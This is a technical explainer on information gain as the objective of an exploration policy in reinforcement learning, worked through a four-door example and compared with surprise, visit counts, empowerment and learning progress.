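# Information gain about an unknown environment as the objective of an exploration policy, and how it differs from maximising reward

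## An agent that does not know how its environment works

Information gain measures, in bits, how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. Statisticians use it to choose experiments. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the consequences of their actions, use it to direct exploration. An agent in an unfamiliar environment picks the actions from which it expects to learn the most about how that environment responds. The more usual objective in the field is to collect reward. The two objectives can favour different actions, because a one-bit observation that shows which of two actions yields more reward can be less informative than an observation that has no bearing on reward.

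### The environment as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The transition function is the rule that supplies this probability for every state, action and next state. "Markov" refers to an assumption, which Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write as an equality:

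p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent sees the full state. If it saw only part of it, it would have to infer which state it was in as well as learn how the environment behaves, and the model would be a partially observable MDP.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Leaving rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory is a product, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds up one step at a time:

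p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent controls only the π factors. It cannot alter the transition function, but its choices determine which parts of that function it observes.

The task reward r(s, a) is the payment that a task attaches to taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of these payments along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

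G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. When the agent knows in advance how many steps it has, γ can be 1. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent already knows the transition and reward functions, and the states and actions are few enough to list, dynamic programming can compute that policy and the agent has no reason to explore.

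### Belief and Bayes' rule

Exploration matters when the agent does not know the transition function. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each candidate transition function θ. This distribution is the agent's belief, and its initial belief is its prior. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) give two main reasons for this approach in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. The belief provides a principled basis for deciding how much to explore, and designers can encode what they already know in the prior.

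Suppose action a in state s has led to s′. Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(θ) = b(θ) × p(s′ | s, a, θ) / p(s′ | s, a)

The denominator is the agent's prediction before the step, the average of the candidates' predictions weighted by b. If s′ was twice as probable under some candidate as under this average, that candidate's weight doubles. The agent updates its belief only after seeing an outcome. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Planning to Be Surprised* that choosing an action does not by itself tell the agent anything about the environment.

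When there are finitely many states and actions, the agent's beliefs are easy to update. Sun and colleagues give each state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, specified by one count for each possible next state. After each transition, Bayes' rule adds 1 to the count for the next state that occurred. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the sum of the counts for that pair. With only two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution becomes the Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1), which starts with a count of 1 for each next state, is the uniform distribution, under which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

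The agent can learn only what its candidate models can express. Sun and colleagues give the example of an unknown number θ that affects the predictions only through its sign. However long the agent explores, it will learn only whether θ is positive or negative. Bayes' rule also does not guarantee that the true dynamics are among the candidates.

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot respond to what the agent has learned since it was last there, so Sun and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Including the agent's belief in the state has the same effect. This gives a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which each step updates both the agent's position and its belief. Exact planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP is computationally intractable, according to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012).

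### A hall with four doors

A hall has four doors, each leading to a red room or a blue room. As an MDP, this has three states (the hall, the red room and the blue room) and four actions. In the hall, each action takes the agent through a different door. In either room, every action leads back to the hall, and the agent knows this. Trying a door therefore takes two steps, out and back. The agent always sees the colour of the room it has entered.

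| Door | Probability that it leads to the blue room | The agent's belief at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either 0 or 1, because the door always leads to the same room | Even odds on 0 and 1 |
| 2 | ½, as with a fair coin | Certain |
| 3 | A fixed number q between 0 and 1 | Every value of q equally plausible: Beta(1, 1) |
| 4 | 0, because the door always leads to the red room | Certain |

The agent treats the doors as independent, so it learns nothing about the others by going through one. A candidate transition function is therefore defined by two unknowns, the room behind door 1 and the value of q. The rooms have no task reward until a task assigns one.

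### Learnable uncertainty and irreducible noise

Before its first trip, the agent gives the blue room a probability of one half behind each of the three doors, but its uncertainty differs from door to door. At door 1 it lacks a fact that one trip will supply. At door 2 it already knows the transition probabilities exactly, so further trips would not help it predict the next room. Door 3 combines the two cases. The probability of one half is the average of q under the uniform prior, and the agent can learn q from repeated trips. But even if it knew that q was 0.7, it could not predict the next room with certainty.

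Epistemic, or learnable, uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, is the randomness that remains when the transition function is fully known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the statistical tradition long treated uncertainty as nearly synonymous with probability, but a single probability of one half hides the difference between doors 1 and 2. An agent can also lose this distinction by committing to one hypothesis. Its uncertainty about outcomes is then purely aleatoric, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, because it treats that hypothesis as certain. If the agent in the hall replaced its belief about q with the best guess of one half, door 3 would look exactly like door 2, and the agent would expect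 to learn nothing from it.

One can tell the two kinds apart by checking whether the candidate transition functions disagree. All of them give door 2 the same even odds, but for door 1 some assign probability 1 to one outcome and the rest assign probability 1 to another. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) builds an exploration algorithm on this difference, reserving "uncertainty" for what the agent can learn and calling the noise "risk". The method uses several learned models to predict the next state, and treats a spread of outcomes that all the models predict as noise and disagreement between their predictions as a gap in knowledge.

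The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model, as *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) states explicitly. For instance, *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) classes measurement noise as aleatoric, but an engineer who could fit a better sensor might count part of it as reducible. Within a given MDP the distinction is unambiguous, because the states and actions are fixed and any randomness in the true transition function is aleatoric.

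### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory make these ideas measurable. Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, and runs a test that points to the correct one nine times in ten. Whatever the result, Bayes' rule moves the agent's belief from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the hypothesis the test points to.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

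H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report which outcome occurred. For two outcomes, it is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits at 90:10, and 0 when one outcome is certain.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same possibilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed per report when someone uses a code designed for q but the outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence is 0.53 bits with the 90:10 belief first and the 50:50 belief second, and 0.74 bits in the reverse order. Sun and colleagues and Shyam and colleagues both define information gain with the new belief first and the old belief second, so the test yields 0.53 bits.

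Mutual information measures how much two uncertain quantities have to do with each other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the average number of bits that seeing Y saves in reporting X. The mutual information between the hypothesis and the test result is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This matches the divergence because expected information gain, the average of the divergence over the outcomes the agent predicts, equals the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown.

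Many papers use natural logarithms and so measure information in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a continuous unknown such as q, the sums become integrals, and entropy is no longer a count of bits and can be negative. KL divergence and mutual information keep their meaning, which is one reason to define learning through them.

### Pure exploration and the trade-off with earning

An agent that explores while performing a task has to balance learning about its environment against collecting reward. According to Amin and colleagues, an agent that stays within a small part of the environment makes worse decisions because its knowledge is limited, while one that keeps seeking out unfamiliar parts gives up immediate reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in principle, the solution to a Bayes-adaptive MDP, called the Bayes-optimal policy, balances exploration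 and exploitation optimally. This policy gathers information only to the extent that the information is expected to increase the return.

Pure exploration removes the conflict by giving the agent a phase in which task reward does not count. The phrase is used for two different situations. Murphy introduces it through regret, the reward an agent forgoes compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to keep the total regret over all steps small. In pure exploration, only regret at the last step matters, so the agent may act badly while it learns, provided that its final choice is good. The agent still has a task and can concentrate on whatever is relevant to it. For Shyam and colleagues, pure exploration means learning an accurate model of the transition function from as few transitions as possible, whatever the reward function. Their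 agent will later use the model for several tasks, including some that nobody has specified yet, so it has no reason to skip any part of the environment it could learn about.

Information gain as an objective belongs most naturally to this second situation. In Amin and colleagues' classification, it falls under reward-free exploration, where task reward plays no part in the choice of actions. That class also includes blind methods, which act at random, but an agent that maximises information gain uses its belief to decide where to go.

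### Origins of the idea

The measure is older than reinforcement learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's theory of communication to a statistician's prior over an unknown parameter, for use in experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, report that statisticians still call the result Lindley's measure and use it to develop priors and design experiments. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, made information gain the reward of a learning agent. Their agent counted the transitions it observed and learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with a reward at each step for the amount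 by which its estimated probabilities had just changed. This differed from Lindley's measure because the agent had only observed frequencies, with no prior or belief over transition functions, though one of the three proposed formulas was based on the KL divergence between successive estimates. In a test environment of 100 states, only one of which had random transitions to learn about, the agent needed 26 million steps to bring the entropy of its model to within half a per cent of the true value, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion. Sun and colleagues supplied the Bayesian theory in 2011. They defined the gain on a belief and showed how an agent can, at least in principle, plan a sequence of actions to maximise the total gain it expects. Their experiments used only small finite MDPs. In 2019, Shyam and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous states, using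 a set of neural networks in place of an exact belief. They called the objective the "utility of an exploration policy", meaning the information gain expected from the transitions that the policy would bring about.

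## The number of bits gained from one transition

When action a in state s leads to s′, the agent's information gain is the KL divergence of its new belief b′ from its old belief b:

IG(s, a, s′) = KL(b′ ‖ b) = Σ b′(θ) log₂ [b′(θ) / b(θ)]

At door 1 the agent goes from even odds to certainty, so the sum has only one nonzero term, 1 × log₂(1 / ½), and the gain is 1 bit.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) explains a justification for the logarithm that comes from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every candidate and is later scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. The forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. If the forecaster's model is right, the expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment improves this score.

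The agent knows the gain of a transition only once it has seen s′. To compare actions beforehand, it averages over the next states it thinks possible, weighting each by its own prediction:

EIG(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) IG(s, a, s′)

### From beliefs to predictions

This formula requires the agent to compute a new belief for every possible next state. Three steps remove that requirement. Because s and a stay fixed throughout, the notation omits them and uses p(s′ | θ) for candidate θ's prediction and p(s′) for the average prediction, weighted by the belief.

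Start with the ratio inside the logarithm. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by p(s′ | θ) / p(s′), so this is also the ratio of the new weight to the old:

IG = Σ_θ b′(θ) log₂ [p(s′ | θ) / p(s′)]

Now average over next states. By Bayes' rule again, p(s′) b′(θ) equals b(θ) p(s′ | θ), the joint probability that θ is the true transition function and s′ the next state. The new belief drops out:

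EIG = Σ_s′ Σ_θ b(θ) p(s′ | θ) log₂ [p(s′ | θ) / p(s′)]

This is the mutual information between the next state and the transition function, as Sun and colleagues showed. Finally, write the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms and sum each part separately:

EIG = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

Shyam and colleagues derive this last form, the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the candidates' predictions. It is zero when every candidate with positive weight makes the same prediction, and large when the candidates each make confident predictions that conflict.

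The agent can evaluate this expression before acting, because it contains only the current belief and the predictions that follow from it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) emphasises that an agent can compute the realised gain only "in retrospect", which is awkward for an algorithm that plans ahead, while the expected gain lets it score transitions it has never made.

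Mutual information is symmetric, so the information the agent expects to gain about the transition function from seeing the next state equals how much better it would expect to predict that state if it knew the transition function exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) accordingly treats the expected gain as an estimate of how much unlimited data would improve the model's prediction.

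### The four doors in bits

| Door | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Expected gain, first visit | Expected gain, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At doors 1, 2 and 3, the agent gives blue and red even odds, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. If the agent knew the transition function, the entropy would be 0 bits at door 1 and still 1 bit at door 2. At door 3 it would depend on q, ranging from 1 bit if q is ½ to almost 0 if q is near 0 or 1. Averaged over the uniform belief about q, it is half a nat, or 0.721 bits.

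Suppose the first visit to door 3 led to the blue room. The belief is now Beta(2, 1), so the agent gives blue a probability of ⅔, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.918 bits. The average entropy of the candidates' predictions is still 0.721 bits, so a second visit has an expected gain of 0.197 bits. By symmetry, the expected gain would be the same if the first visit had led to the red room.

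At door 3 the agent has no idea what q is, and q could be any of infinitely many numbers, while at door 1 it only has to tell two cases apart. Door 3 still scores much lower because the expected gain measures only what the agent can learn from one visit, and a single room is weak evidence about q. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) examines whether mutual information is a suitable measure of a learner's ignorance. Door 3's low score is a reason for doubt, but it covers only one visit, and the agent can learn more by going back.

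### Counts and the rate of decline

For Dirichlet beliefs the agent needs no integration. If the counts for a state-action pair are n₁, …, n_S, with total n, then Sun and colleagues give the expected gain in nats as

g = ln n − ψ(n + 1) − Σ (nₛ / n) [ln nₛ − ψ(nₛ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It behaves much like a logarithm, and for positive whole numbers it satisfies ψ(m + 1) = ψ(m) + 1/m. At door 3 both counts start at 1, so the formula reduces to ln 2 − ψ(3) + ψ(2) = ln 2 − ½, which is about 0.193 nats, or 0.279 bits.

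The formula also shows how quickly the gain shrinks. Define f(x) = x [ψ(x + 1) − ln x], a function that rises from 0 towards ½ as x grows. Then

g = (1/n) [f(n₁) + … + f(n_S) − f(n)]

Since n is at least as large as any single count, the subtracted term outweighs or equals one of the S terms before it. Each of the others is less than ½. Hence

g < (S − 1) / 2n nats

The total n includes the counts from the prior, so at door 3 it is 2 before the first visit. The bound there is 0.361 bits, and the true value is 0.279. After 98 visits n is 100, and another visit can be worth at most 0.007 bits on average. At the same n, the bound for a state-action pair with eleven possible next states is ten times the bound for a pair with two. Once the agent has seen every next state many times, the gain is close to the bound, and doubling the number of visits roughly halves the gain.

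### Gaining information and becoming less certain

Lindley measured the information from an experiment by the fall in entropy, H(b) − H(b′), and Caron and colleagues define the gain of a transition in the same way. On average this agrees with the divergence. For a particular observation it may not, and the fall can even be negative. The second visit to door 3, after a first visit that led to the blue room, is an example:

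| Second room | Probability | Divergence of new belief from old | Fall in entropy of the belief about q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | ⅔ | 0.104 | 0.345 |
| Red | ⅓ | 0.383 | −0.098 |
| Average | | 0.197 | 0.197 |

After one blue room, the agent's belief favours high values of q. A red room removes that preference and leaves the belief more spread out, so the agent is less certain than before. The red room still changes the belief more than a second blue room would have, and the divergence measures that change. Ebrahimi and colleagues note the limitation that the divergence detects a change of belief but does not show which of the two beliefs is more informative.

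No divergence is negative, so the expected gain, which equals the average fall in entropy, cannot be negative either. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) quotes Lindley's statement that "any experiment is informative, on the average", provided that the candidates differ in what they predict. Intuitively, observations that spread the belief out are improbable under the agent's own beliefs, so they carry little weight in the average.

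But that average uses the agent's predictions, which may not match the environment. Gureckis distinguishes this "subjective" expectation from the "empirical" one, which is taken over the data that actually arrive. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which the prior was so inaccurate that every early data point was surprising. Entropy then rose on average as well as in single cases.

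Another advantage of the divergence over the fall in entropy is that it does not depend on how the agent labels the possibilities. Suppose the agent described door 3 by r = q², the chance of two blue rooms in a row, instead of q. Each value of q corresponds to exactly one value of r, so the agent knows just as much either way. But after the red room, the entropy of its belief about r falls by 0.383 bits, while the entropy of its belief about q rises by 0.098 bits. The divergence is 0.383 bits under both labels, because relabelling rescales the old and new beliefs by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that this holds for every one-to-one relabelling. The expected gain does not depend on labels either, because its last form contains only the candidates' predictions and weights.

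### What the bits are relative to

The gain depends on the prior. Here are three beliefs an agent might hold about door 3 before its first visit, each of which gives the blue room a probability of one half.

| Prior | What the agent expects | Expected gain, first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | The door nearly always leads to the same room | 0.806 bits |
| Beta(1, 1) | Every value of q is equally plausible | 0.279 bits |
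| Beta(50, 50) | The door is close to a fair coin | 0.007 bits |

The door is the same in each case. A claim that a door "contains" 0.279 bits is therefore incomplete until someone states the prior.

When a prior is confident and wrong, the expected gain is a poor forecast of the realised gain. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 99 per cent to door 4 always leading to the red room, and 1 per cent to it always leading to the blue room. The expected gain of a visit is 0.081 bits. If the door in fact leads to the blue room, the visit yields log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, about 80 times as much. An agent that ranks doors by expected gain would put door 4 well below door 3, even though it is most mistaken about door 4. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes the expected gain as a "potential information gain" that holds according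 to the learner's own simulator. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* contrasts it with a "true" expected gain, averaged over the process that actually generates the data.

An agent cannot correct a dogmatic prior through experience, because Bayes' rule multiplies weights and a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. If the agent is certain that door 2 leads to the blue room half the time, but it really does so nine times in ten, the expected gain is still zero, and a thousand visits would not change the belief or the score. An expected gain of zero means that all the candidates with nonzero weight make the same prediction, which may be wrong.

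The set of candidates can cause the same failure even when the prior spreads its weight widely across them. Suppose door 3 alternated, blue then red then blue. Every candidate treats the visits as independent draws with a fixed q, so none can represent the pattern. The agent would grow more and more confident that q is one half, and its expected gain would sink towards zero, even though anyone who had noticed the alternation could predict the next room perfectly. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model class misspecified when no parameter value reproduces the true process, and warns that the updated belief is then unreliable or biased. More ordinary kinds of misspecification are common in practice. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) considers outliers and wrong assumptions about the noise distribution.

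A shrinking gain is not evidence that the agent's model is right. Sun and colleagues remark that their bounds hold for any sequence of observations, including sequences of probability zero. If the agent has a Dirichlet belief about where a door leads, the expected gain falls predictably as observations accumulate, whether or not the belief is approaching the truth. Caron and colleagues prove that the belief concentrates on the truth and the gain goes to zero if the prior gives weight to the neighbourhood of the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, an early paper on criteria based on information gain, says that assuming a correct hypothesis space "may prove to be their main weakness".

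Abdulsamad and colleagues explain that errors in the model do so much damage here because the calculation uses the model twice, once to update the belief after each outcome and once to weight the outcomes in the average. They propose assuming that the data come from the least favourable process within a fixed KL divergence of the model, and choosing the experiment that yields the most information under that assumption. The corresponding update raises each candidate's prediction to a power α, between 0 and 1, before multiplying it by the candidate's current weight. At door 3, a visit would then add α to one of the counts, where Bayes' rule adds 1. The agent therefore grows confident more slowly, but someone must still choose α before seeing any data, based on how far they trust the model. The method also doesn't help the agent that is certain about door 2, because a candidate with zero weight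 stays at zero whatever the value of α.

### Estimates from an ensemble of learned models

When a neural network predicts the next state, no table of counts summarises the belief, and exact updating is out of reach. In the method of Shyam and colleagues, an ensemble of N trained networks stands in for the belief, each with a weight of 1/N, as if these were the only candidates. The expected gain becomes

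EIG ≈ H((1/N) Σᵢ p(s′ | s, a, θᵢ)) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(p(s′ | s, a, θᵢ))

The method relies on how the networks generalise. Training pulls them towards the same prediction where the agent has plenty of data, so the score is low there, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Shyam and colleagues used three networks in a small discrete test environment, a chain of states. These networks differed only in their random starting weights, but they disagreed enough about transitions the agent had not yet tried. The researchers used 32 networks for simulated robots.

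A handful of models approximates a belief poorly, even when the models are drawn at random from it. If an agent drew two values of q at random from the uniform belief about door 3 and applied the formula to them, it would get 0.148 bits on average, about half the true 0.279, because a small sample tends to understate the spread of the belief. Trained networks are also not a random sample. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, the ensemble gives a score of zero in a region where the agent knows nothing, as a dogmatic prior would.

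Noise can push the estimate in the opposite direction. Shyam and colleagues added a trap to their chain, a state near the start where the agent stays put or moves on with equal probability whatever it does. An exact belief about this state would soon resemble the one about door 2. But the three networks had been trained on different outcomes for the same input, and their predictions kept differing because they remained sensitive to the particular samples. This difference, which reflected pure noise, masked the weaker signal from unexplored states further away. The agent still explored the chain, but more slowly.

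Continuous states bring a further difficulty. Each network now predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no closed form. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace Shannon's entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂(X) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx

This entropy does have a closed form for such mixtures. When it replaces Shannon entropy, the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions is the Jensen-Rényi divergence. Shyam and colleagues call this divergence "functionally equivalent" to the Jensen-Shannon version, but that claim is too strong. According to *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008), the identity that turns the Shannon version into an average of KL divergences has no Rényi counterpart, so the Jensen-Rényi divergence measures disagreement, not expected information gain.

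Information gain measured with Rényi entropy can be negative. The gain is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. *Interpretations of Renyi Entropies And Divergences* notes that Rényi entropy stops being concave above order 1, and concavity keeps this difference from turning negative. Take two equally weighted models, one certain of a particular next state and the other spreading its prediction evenly over that state and fifteen more. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.83 bits, but the order-2 version is −0.25. An agent using the order-2 version would avoid a transition that could settle which model is right.

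The problem arises when models differ greatly in how much noise they predict. Shyam and colleagues adjusted the predicted variances for another reason, to stop the agent from wasting effort on matching tiny variances in a nearly deterministic environment. A setting λ between 0 and 1 moves every variance towards a common upper limit. The variances are unchanged at λ = 1 and all equal at λ = 0. They set λ to 0.1 for all the robots. With variances that similar, the score depends mostly on how far apart the predicted means are and is unlikely to be negative.

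An ensemble also limits the gain, however much there is to learn about the environment. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIG* that replacing the belief with a finite set of models reduces exploration to finding out which model is correct. With N equally weighted models, the gain is at most log₂ N bits, or 1.58 bits for three networks and 5 for 32. If 32 networks make sharp predictions that do not overlap, a single next state identifies the best of them, and the exact Jensen-Shannon score is already 5 bits. Moving the predictions twice as far apart leaves the score unchanged, so the agent cannot tell a moderate gap in its knowledge from an enormous one. A planner that credits each step only with what earlier steps left unresolved then gives later steps no credit. Retraining on new data creates new disagreements among the networks, so the limit applies separately to each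 generation of models.

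## Information gain compared with surprise, novelty, coverage and control

Researchers give exploring agents many rewards besides information gain, and often call all of them "curiosity". Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) show in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* that an agent can keep the same way of forming beliefs and selecting actions while its designer changes the quantity it maximises. We can therefore use the hall with four doors to compare these rewards while keeping the agent and its initial belief fixed.

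### Surprise and prediction error

The surprisal of a next state is −log₂ p(s′ | s, a), where p is the agent's average prediction. Improbable outcomes have high surprisal. The expected surprisal of an action is the entropy of the average prediction, so the formula for expected information gain can be rearranged:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + average entropy of the candidates' predictions

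The last term is the agent's estimate of the irreducible noise. In bits, the two objectives compare as follows:

| Door | Surprisal, first visit | Second visit | After many visits | Information gain, first visit | Second visit | After many visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.721 on average | 0.279 | 0.197 | near 0 |
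| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Door 2 yields 1 bit of expected surprisal on every visit, but never any information. No door can yield more expected surprisal than that, so an agent that maximises surprisal could go through door 2 every time, never find out where door 1 leads, and still have the best possible expected score.

Information gain equals surprisal when every candidate transition function is deterministic, as with Door 1. An observation then rules out the candidates that predicted something else, and Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each remaining candidate by 1/p(s′). The information gain is therefore log₂ [1/p(s′)], the surprisal. Ranking actions by either quantity also gives the same order if the noise is equal everywhere, because surprisal then exceeds information gain by the same amount for every action.

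That second equivalence does not always hold in practice. Caron and colleagues tested both objectives in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their agents planned with an ensemble of learned models and added either predictive entropy or expected information gain to the task reward. When the noise varied with position and speed, the information-gain agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for the entropy agent. With constant noise, the two bonuses should in theory have ranked actions alike, but the figures were 17 and 10. Caron and colleagues point out that errors in the learned model can distort entropy even when the true noise is constant.

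Prediction error is the distance between the next state that a model predicts and the one that occurs. It requires only one model and no belief, so it is one of the exploration rewards that need the least compute. If the agent in the hall codes blue as 1 and red as 0 and predicts the average, it predicts ½ at door 2, and its squared error is ¼ on every visit, however long it trains. At door 1 the squared error is ¼ on the first visit and zero afterwards. Prediction error therefore has the same flaw as surprisal, and is justified in the same way where there is little noise.

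### Visit counts and coverage

A count bonus rewards the agent for actions it has rarely tried. Typical forms are 1/N(s, a) and β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s and β is a constant. In the hall, this agent would use all four doors equally often. It would keep returning to doors 2 and 4 even though it has nothing to learn about them, but it would never get stuck at either one.

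Counts are a good substitute for information gain when the agent has a separate Dirichlet belief about each state-action pair. Suppose it starts with Beta(1, 1) for a door and goes through 98 times. If the two rooms came up equally often, the next visit has an expected gain of 0.0072 bits. If the same room came up every time, it is 0.0061 bits. The gain depends much more on the number of visits than on what the agent saw, so choosing the action with the highest gain is nearly the same as choosing the least-tried one. The two rankings differ when pairs have different numbers of possible next states, when the prior already includes knowledge (as at doors 2 and 4), or when one observation is informative about several pairs. The usual count bonus shrinks as 1/√N, while the gain shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the bonus remains significant relative to task reward for longer.

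In large environments the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can replace literal counts with pseudo-counts, which are derived from a model of how often different observations occur. Caron and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bellemare and colleagues that counts and pseudo-counts can be interpreted as the information gain of an agent with such a model. This information is about which observations occur, not directly about how the environment responds to actions. Caron and colleagues add that counts are awkward for planning, because the agent needs a second model to predict its future counts.

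Other methods count states instead of actions. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define novelty as −log [N(s) / ΣN], the surprisal of a state given how often the agent has been there. A closely related objective is the entropy of the distribution of visited states, which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. In the hall example, the agent must spend half its steps in the hall, so the most even split is a half, a quarter and a quarter, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. An agent that always goes through door 2 achieves this perfect coverage in the long run but leaves the other two doors unexplored.

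Coverage is still useful in its own right. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues argue in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025) that an agent in a changing world should keep visiting every region, since something valuable may appear in a place it already understands. An agent that seeks information gain but believes the environment is fixed has no reason to return to such a place.

### Control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what follows. For one step it is

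E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where the maximum is over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. A state has high empowerment if the agent can choose among many distinguishable outcomes. This is also mutual information, but between the next state and the action, whereas expected information gain is between the next state and the transition function.

Under its initial belief, the agent has an empowerment of 0.32 bits in the hall, because door 4 reliably leads to the red room and the other three doors seem equally likely to lead to either room. Every action in either room leads back to the hall, so empowerment there is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any door. If it found that door 1 leads to the blue room, the hall's empowerment would rise to 1 bit, because it could then choose either colour. But an agent that computes empowerment from its present model does not count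 that increase when it chooses a door.

Mantiuk and colleagues compared empowerment with a form of information gain in a grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid off the ice into the lava. The sum of the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. Adding a reward for control can therefore help when some experiments are dangerous, but control is a poor guide to what the agent has yet to learn. Empowerment is also hard to compute, and Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe the full objective as intractable in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*.

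### Learning progress

Learning progress is the improvement in an agent's predictions. A first visit to door 3 lowers the expected surprisal of the next visit from 1 bit to 0.918, a progress of 0.082 bits. The expected information gain falls by the same amount, from 0.279 to 0.197, because the noise term does not change. Measured this way, learning progress is the amount by which one visit reduces the expected information gain of the next. It is 1 bit at door 1 and zero at doors 2 and 4.

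Like information gain, this objective ignores known noise, but it undervalues subjects that take many observations to learn. Under a Dirichlet belief, information gain shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the total count, while the progress shrinks as 1/n². Some authors call both quantities information gain, which makes the difference easy to miss. Mantiuk and colleagues' "predicted information gain" is the expected KL divergence between the agent's predictions after and before an observation, not between its beliefs. At door 3 it is 0.082 bits.

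*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) estimates learning progress with two neural networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this predicted old error minus the logarithm of the actual new error. Noise affects both terms, so on average it largely cancels.

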